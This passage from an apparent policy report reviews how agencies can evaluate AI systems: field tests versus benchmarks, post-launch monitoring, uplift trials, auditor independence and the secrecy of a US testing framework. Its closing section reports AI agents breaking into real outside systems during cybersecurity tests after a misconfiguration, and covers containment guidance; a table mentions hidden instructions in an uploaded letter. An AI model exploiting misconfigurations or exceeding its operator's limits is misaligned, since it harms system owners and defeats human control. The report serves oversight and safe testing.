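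| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The fixed prompts made the travel planner and television guide look safer than they did in field testing, and the meal planner look riskier. The same pattern appears in the annotators' ratings alone, so it doesn't come from adding the questionnaires. A benchmark can therefore overstate or understate risk, so an agency can't correct for this by taking a few points off every score.

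The meal planner's result also depends heavily on the method of combining scores. In all three examples, the overall score equals the worst score among the three levels. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes from only eight fixed prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including one that asked for the food "the more raw, the better". Taking the worst score is a reasonable precaution, but evaluators should check whether real users ask anything similar.

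Testers and annotators also disagreed in field testing, where testers saw less risk in the travel planner (1.67 against 3.06) and the meal planner (2.03 against 3.56) but more in the television guide (5.00 against 3.58). User satisfaction is worth measuring, but it can't replace an expert check, because a traveller may like a fluent itinerary without noticing that it misses the last train.

Expert checks also have problems. In the annotations that NIST labels "non-calibrated", annotators reported a broken rule in 185 cases, reported none in 445, and couldn't tell in 111. In the calibrated set, they reported a broken rule in 49 cases and none in 218. Excluding unclear cases, annotators reported violations in 29% of the non-calibrated set and 18% of the calibrated set. The sets may cover different conversations, but a gap that large is a reason to train annotators together before relying on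 their counts.

ARIA's field tests are still simulations, because the testers only imagined needing a meal or a trip. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for certification or oversight. It is useful to agencies as a pattern to follow, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning evaluations in the same style.

### What monitoring adds

Tests before launch cannot include next year's rule change or the habits staff develop once they trust a tool. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes what agencies can learn by measuring a system after launch. The report, NIST AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts. It divides monitoring into six categories. The examples on the right are invented.

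| Category | Question | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Accuracy falls after the income limits change |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Replies slow down at the start of each month |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Caseworkers stop checking its answers |
| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | An uploaded letter contains hidden instructions |
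| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | It keeps claimants' records for too long |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Fewer eligible people finish their applications |

A benchmark can help with the first of these and parts of the fourth, but the others depend mostly on the office and the people it serves. For example, caseworkers may make more wrong decisions even though a chatbot's accuracy stays the same, because they have stopped looking for its mistakes.

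Monitoring is hard partly because real questions don't come with an answer key, so someone has to check a sample of answers. Small changes take many checks to detect. An office needs to check about 1,060 answers from before a change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a chatbot's error rate from 5% to 8%. At five minutes per answer, each sample takes almost 90 hours to check. Checking the riskiest answers first will find more mistakes for the same effort, but the office also needs a random sample to estimate the overall error rate.

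The information may also be spread across several organisations. The vendor may hold the conversation logs, a cloud provider the records of failures, and the agency may hold the final decisions on claims. Rao and colleagues report that organisations share too little about data, model components and incidents, and that they struggle to hire people who can do this work. Experts also hadn't agreed on how often to monitor, how much to automate, or how to avoid burdening users with requests for feedback.

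Some of these problems are easier to solve before an agency signs the contract, when it can require access to logs, notice of any change to the model, and quick reports of incidents. Before the system arrives, the agency should also record how often its staff make mistakes, because it can't measure that baseline afterwards.

### For misuse, the question is uplift

A security agency cares about uplift, the help an AI system gives a malicious person beyond what they could get by other means. A benchmark of difficult science questions is a weak proxy for uplift because the person might find the same answers in a textbook or lack the practical skill to use them. A model that scores only moderately on exam questions may still be very good at spotting why a novice's experiment keeps failing.

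The standard way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers choose a harmless task that needs similar skills and recruit people like those the agency is worried about. They assign each person at random to work with or without the AI system, with the same time and equipment. Graders who don't know who had the system then judge the results. In the simplest case:

uplift = success rate with the system − success rate without it

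What an uplift trial measures depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If that group has only internet search, the trial measures the effect of AI assistance as a whole. If it also has last year's open-weight models, the trial measures what the new model adds, which is more relevant to whether releasing it would increase the danger. A new model could show large uplift in the first kind of trial and almost none in the second.

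#### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an eight-week trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading language models. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the other group. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

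Someone who saw only the models' strong scores on biology questions would probably have expected a larger effect. But the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. The two percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% with 80% probability would have required about 430 people in each group. Models have also improved greatly since mid-2025, so an agency shouldn't treat this result as reassurance about current ones.

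Scoring each stage separately gets more information from a small trial, because more people succeed at the early stages. These scores don't fully replace the final outcome, since a model might help with every stage except the one where most people fail.

#### Keeping the groups apart

Keeping the control group away from AI for eight weeks is difficult. Suppose a system raises the success rate from 10% to 20%, but 30% of the control group secretly uses it at home. The control group's success rate will then be 13%, and researchers will measure an uplift of seven points instead of ten. People also get better at using AI, and a developer may change its model during the trial. Paskov and colleagues found that practitioners were beginning to respond with standard task libraries and with testing systems that keep a record of each version.

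Shared tasks would make trials easier to compare, and official guidance could encourage their use, so agencies that rely on such trials have good reason to comment on NIST's draft on uplift, SP 2400-801. They would benefit most from clear practices on the choice of control group, participants' skills, the smallest effect a trial should be able to detect, and how to report outdated results.

Few agencies can afford a large trial for each new model. A cheaper approach is to start with benchmarks and expert review, and run a trial only when the results suggest that a model could help with a step that stops most novices. An agency that does this may miss a model that scores poorly on benchmarks but is good at guiding novices through the work.

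### Can a small agency borrow someone else's results?

Local tests are better evidence about local work, but they take time that a small office may not have. Suppose an office writes 200 questions from past cases, with two people each spending 15 minutes on every question, and then spends three minutes grading each answer from three products. This takes 130 hours of staff time. If ten offices divide the writing and grading for 150 questions on federal rules, and each handles only 50 more on its own state's rules, the time falls to about 42 hours per office. The shared questions would probably also be better, because more people would check them.

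The 50 local questions would expose a serious problem but not a rare one. If a product gets all of them right, its true error rate on local questions could still be about 6%. A perfect score may be good enough to begin a supervised trial of a tool that drafts replies for caseworkers to check, but it isn't enough for a chatbot that tells claimants whether they qualify.

An office can more safely use outside test results for abilities that don't depend on its own rules or clients, such as resisting hijacking or reading scanned forms. It should first check that the tested version, settings and safeguards match the product on offer. NIST's AITE programme could eventually supply such results.

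In the United States, agencies should also get help through USAi, a secure General Services Administration (GSA) platform where federal staff can try out AI systems. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) describes a March agreement under which CAISI would help GSA and its partner agencies test performance, security and functionality in users' real work. The two bodies also promised guidelines for assessments before launch and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA added that CAISI would help it choose and interpret benchmarks, and that other agencies would get checklists for their own assessments. GSA expected the work to reduce duplication and costs.

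There is little public evidence of what these promises have produced. In early December 2026, the March signing was still the only item about USAi on NIST's news list for its testing centre. GSA may have published material itself or shared it privately with agencies, so a federal buyer should ask for the guidelines and checklists before writing its own.

The most useful results for USAi to share would be those that link test scores to performance at work. If 20 agencies recorded a product's score before launch and its error rate six months later, the next buyer could see how closely scores usually match later performance on that kind of task. Each agency would need to spend a few days checking a random sample of real answers, and all would have to count errors the same way. A small office could then use a shared score to make a reasonable forecast and test only the cases particular to its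 own work.

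## Who should run the tests, and how much should be published?

An agency that uses someone else's test result has to trust whoever ran the test. The tester needs access to the model, including a version with its safeguards off, and enough expertise to bring out what the model can do. It should be independent of everyone who gains or loses from the result. Somebody also needs the power to compel a developer that refuses to cooperate, and no arrangement in use today meets all four of these requirements.

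| Who tests | Access to the model | Expertise | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete | Knows the model best, but may know little about benefits law or weapons | None | Doesn't need it |
| A firm the developer chooses | Whatever the contract allows | Often high in one field | Limited, since the developer can hire someone else next time | None |
| An accredited third party | Depends on the law or the accreditation scheme | Meets a minimum standard | Better, if someone else assigns the work | Only if a law requires the audit |
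| A government laboratory | By agreement in the US, by law in the EU | Can draw on classified knowledge; may struggle to keep staff | Independent of developers, but not of ministers | None in the US; fines in the EU |

### Developers and the firms they hire

A developer can test a model at every stage of training, switch off its filters and search the training data for test items. Nobody else can do this as easily, so every other arrangement depends partly on the developer's own work. As with any negative result, a developer's report that it found nothing dangerous means little unless it records how hard the staff tried to find something.

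An outside firm may notice what the developer's own staff missed, but a firm that gets 40% of its income from one developer has a reason to word bad results gently. Developers can also shop around for a lenient tester. If two out of ten testing firms are lenient, a developer that chooses its own tester can hire one of them every time, while random assignment would give it one a fifth of the time.

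The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes taking the choice of auditor away from developers. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditing firms against minimum standards, oversee them and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system. The proposal compares this with financial auditing, where an independent board already oversees the auditors. It would go further, because companies still choose their own financial auditors.

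CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, ExecutiveGov reported, so the proposal exaggerates when it says that AI safety claims still rest entirely on developers' own evaluations and on vendors they select. The claim is closer to the truth for buyers, who can read very few of CAISI's evaluations.

If taking part in the plan is optional, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out. Accreditation would also be difficult because it needs an agreed standard for a competent evaluation, and evaluators still disagree about much of the method. The clearinghouse could begin with requirements that are easy to check, such as keeping full transcripts, reporting token limits and declaring other clients.

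#### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), each developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has complied with the law.

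The Illinois law bars the most obvious conflicts of interest between AI developers and their auditors. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on its findings. The auditor must have access to technical experts and may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law, although the developer can restrict note-taking and copying. The developer still chooses the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one.

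Auditing compliance is also different from testing the model. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every biology test it had promised without asking whether those tests measure the risk. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examining the risks of models and the measures against them. What the audits cover may therefore depend on how the first auditors interpret their job.

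Other agencies will probably see little of the results. The developer has to publish only a high-level summary. DLA Piper (2026) found nothing in the law that gives any state body an explicit right to the unredacted report, though the developer must keep the report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. A buyer could learn from the summary that an audit took place, but perhaps not how the model performed on any test.

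### Government laboratories

CAISI gets access to American models through the voluntary agreements described earlier. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called those signed in May a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. ExecutiveGov reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that CAISI's evaluators can work in classified settings. Few commercial auditors could check a model's answers against classified knowledge of how attacks succeed or fail. NIST told its advisers in March that CAISI can also get private benchmarks through agreements with outside organisations such as RAND and SecureBio.

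The centre's position is fragile. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law sets out the centre's responsibilities, so more money alone might not give it the authority to do its job. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* reports that the centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months and that NIST's director took over temporarily.

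The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't settle whether the model complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can request access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

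A law can require developers to give evaluators access to a model, but a reluctant developer may not offer its best advice on prompts and scaffolds. Voluntary access works well when both sides want a quick answer before release, but fails when a developer has something to hide. The best arrangement would combine CAISI's working relationships with a legal right of access that it rarely has to use.

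### What the White House has kept secret

A government laboratory's independence also depends on whether its own government lets it publish. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a classified process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities. It gives the job to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. NIST has only a consulting role.

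The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which get it early to strengthen their defences. The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The Brennan Center, a legal research institute, questions whether CISA can do its share. The agency has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials.

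#### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration carried out the order. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The reported instruction applied only to publication, and CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations internally. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda, without confirming or denying the instruction.

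If there was a complete pause, it was short. The assessments of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 described earlier date from July to September. NIST also lists October guidance on incidents and the November draft on uplift studies.

However, all three assessments concern Chinese models and include American ones only for comparison. This pattern predates June, since the latest report of a pre-release test of an American model on NIST's list dates from when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. CAISI's agreements let it share results with developers confidentially, and most of its 40 or more evaluations were never made public. The June instruction therefore probably changed less than the headlines suggested. If the Journal's report is right, though, the White House can silence the centre without changing any law.

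In *CAISI Letter*, Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) objected to the reported restriction. He accepted the need to protect American models from theft and manipulation, but asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers and that the reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

#### The framework nobody can read

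The order also called for a voluntary framework explaining how developers would work with the government. An official said in August that it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not reveal the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026).

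Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) described the government's first response as 132 pages with nearly everything of interest redacted. The two sides reached an agreement in September. But around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. No public version seems to have appeared by early December.

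*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. A ban on sharing would be a serious problem for UK AISI, which depends on access to American models.

Secrecy may also favour large companies, because those that have read the rules can plan releases around them while small companies have to guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

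Protect Democracy argues more broadly in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the public has no reason to trust the administration to use secret criteria fairly, because it has already retaliated against AI companies. Gizmodo reports, for example, that the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026 after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Outsiders can't check whether the framework is fair, although the designation doesn't show that it is unfair.

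### How good is the case for secrecy?

There are serious reasons to withhold some of this material. Criminals could learn a working attack from a detailed report on a model's hacking, or find out which model to use. A developer that knows the exact threshold for a covered model could train its model to score just below it. Developers may also be less willing to hand over unreleased models if they expect the results to become public.

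These arguments are stronger for test items, working attacks and unfixed flaws than for overall scores. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a government report of a similar score would have revealed little. For an open-weight model, an early warning can help defenders more than attackers, because anyone can download and test the model anyway.

The case for secrecy is weakest for the rules of the process. Publishing who decides, what kind of evidence they use and how a developer can challenge the result would not help anyone break into a computer. If the exact threshold has to stay secret, officials can still describe it in words, for example as the ability to break into a defended network without human help.

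Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. If public tests such as SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro contained many faulty tasks, a classified benchmark probably contains some too, and far fewer people could notice them.

#### An outside check on a classified test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a check that would keep the benchmark classified. The paper mainly objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Under its proposal, the Defense Department would name federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These non-profit laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, work mainly for the government. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still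 make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services.

The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners. A hospital or power company currently can't tell how to qualify for early access to a powerful model. Publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark, so this proposal is easier to adopt.

The research centres would be independent of developers but less independent of the government. The federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage, but a centre may hesitate to tell a major customer that its test is bad. An extra review would also take up part of the 30 days. The assessors could save time by checking the benchmark once, before any model arrives, and then reviewing only results close to the threshold.

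### What an evaluator can publish without spoiling the test

Most of what outsiders need in order to judge a test can be public. The table suggests where an agency could draw the line.

| Part of the evaluation | Publish | Keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | The decision the test will inform | Intelligence about particular attackers |
| Construct | What the test covers and leaves out | Details that would point to a specific weapon or target |
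| Items | How many there are, where they came from and a few examples | Items and answers still in use |
| Protocol | Model version, scaffold, tools, token limits and scoring rule | Successful jailbreaks and hidden scoring checks |
| Results | Scores, baselines, confidence intervals and known faults | Working attacks and unrepaired flaws |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid, who chose the tester, who saw the items and who could block publication | Names of staff who might be at risk |

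Published examples should be retired test items, or new ones that the evaluators wrote for publication. They should be about as difficult as the items in the current test, or readers will misunderstand what a score means.

If outside specialists confidentially check the answers to 60 randomly chosen items and find no errors, the agency can be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the answer key is wrong. It can publish that finding without revealing any of the items.

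An agency can also prove that it didn't change the test after seeing the results. Before testing begins, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the file containing the items and scoring rules. Changing even one character of the file would produce a different code. Nobody can practically work out the items from the code alone, but the agency should add some random text to the file so that nobody can check guesses. An auditor who later sees the file can recalculate the code and check that it matches the published one. A match shows that the test hasn't changed, but doesn't show whether the test is any good.

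The agency can publish some of the withheld material later. It might release the details of an attack once the software's owner has fixed the flaw, and the test items once it retires the benchmark. It should set a review date at the start, since officials otherwise have little reason to revisit what they withheld.

Part of the problem may eventually have a technical solution. In March 2026, CAISI began working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. Such methods could let an agency test a developer's model without the developer revealing the model or the agency revealing its test items.

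### Testing without breaking into real systems

Evaluators who test hacking abilities also have to protect people outside the test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. UK AISI reported a separate incident. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were also taking a cybersecurity test.

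Moving tests from developers to a government laboratory is therefore not enough to make them safe. The risk may even be higher in a laboratory that receives unreleased models with their safeguards removed. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that new American guidance is aimed especially at such models.

That guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits or safeguards its operator has set. An attacker tricking the agent into misbehaving doesn't count, because someone instructed the agent. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to an incident but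 didn't, such as an engineer finding an open internet connection an hour before a test.

An incident still counts under this definition when human error contributed to it. The guidance lists an agent's use of a misconfiguration as an example of a possible control incident, and tells evaluators to expect agents to find such mistakes often.

Before a test, evaluators should give the agent only the access it needs and route its traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only approved addresses. They should use computers that they discard after each run and let agents communicate only through intended channels. They also need a way to shut an agent down quickly, and should rehearse using it. These measures should reduce the chance of more cases like those at Anthropic and OpenAI, although some would make the tests less realistic.

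The agent's instructions should state what it may and may not do. The Anthropic incidents show the limits of this advice, because an agent told that everything is simulated has less reason to be careful with a real computer. Evaluators should therefore check that the simulation is sealed off from real computers before telling the agent that everything is simulated.

During the test, evaluators should watch for unexpected activity and check that their monitoring works. After an incident, they should stop the agent, preserve the evidence and confirm that containment works before restarting. The last three practices concern telling the people affected, the government and the public. Evaluators should tell the owner of an affected system about an incident, even if secrecy might protect their own reputation, because the owner can't repair damage without knowing about it.

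The guidance carries no penalties, and parts of it are unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users among the areas that need more work. An agency that commissions a hacking test can settle some of this in the contract, which should specify who can stop the test outside working hours, who pays for any damage and who will phone the owner if the model reaches a system it wasn't supposed to.
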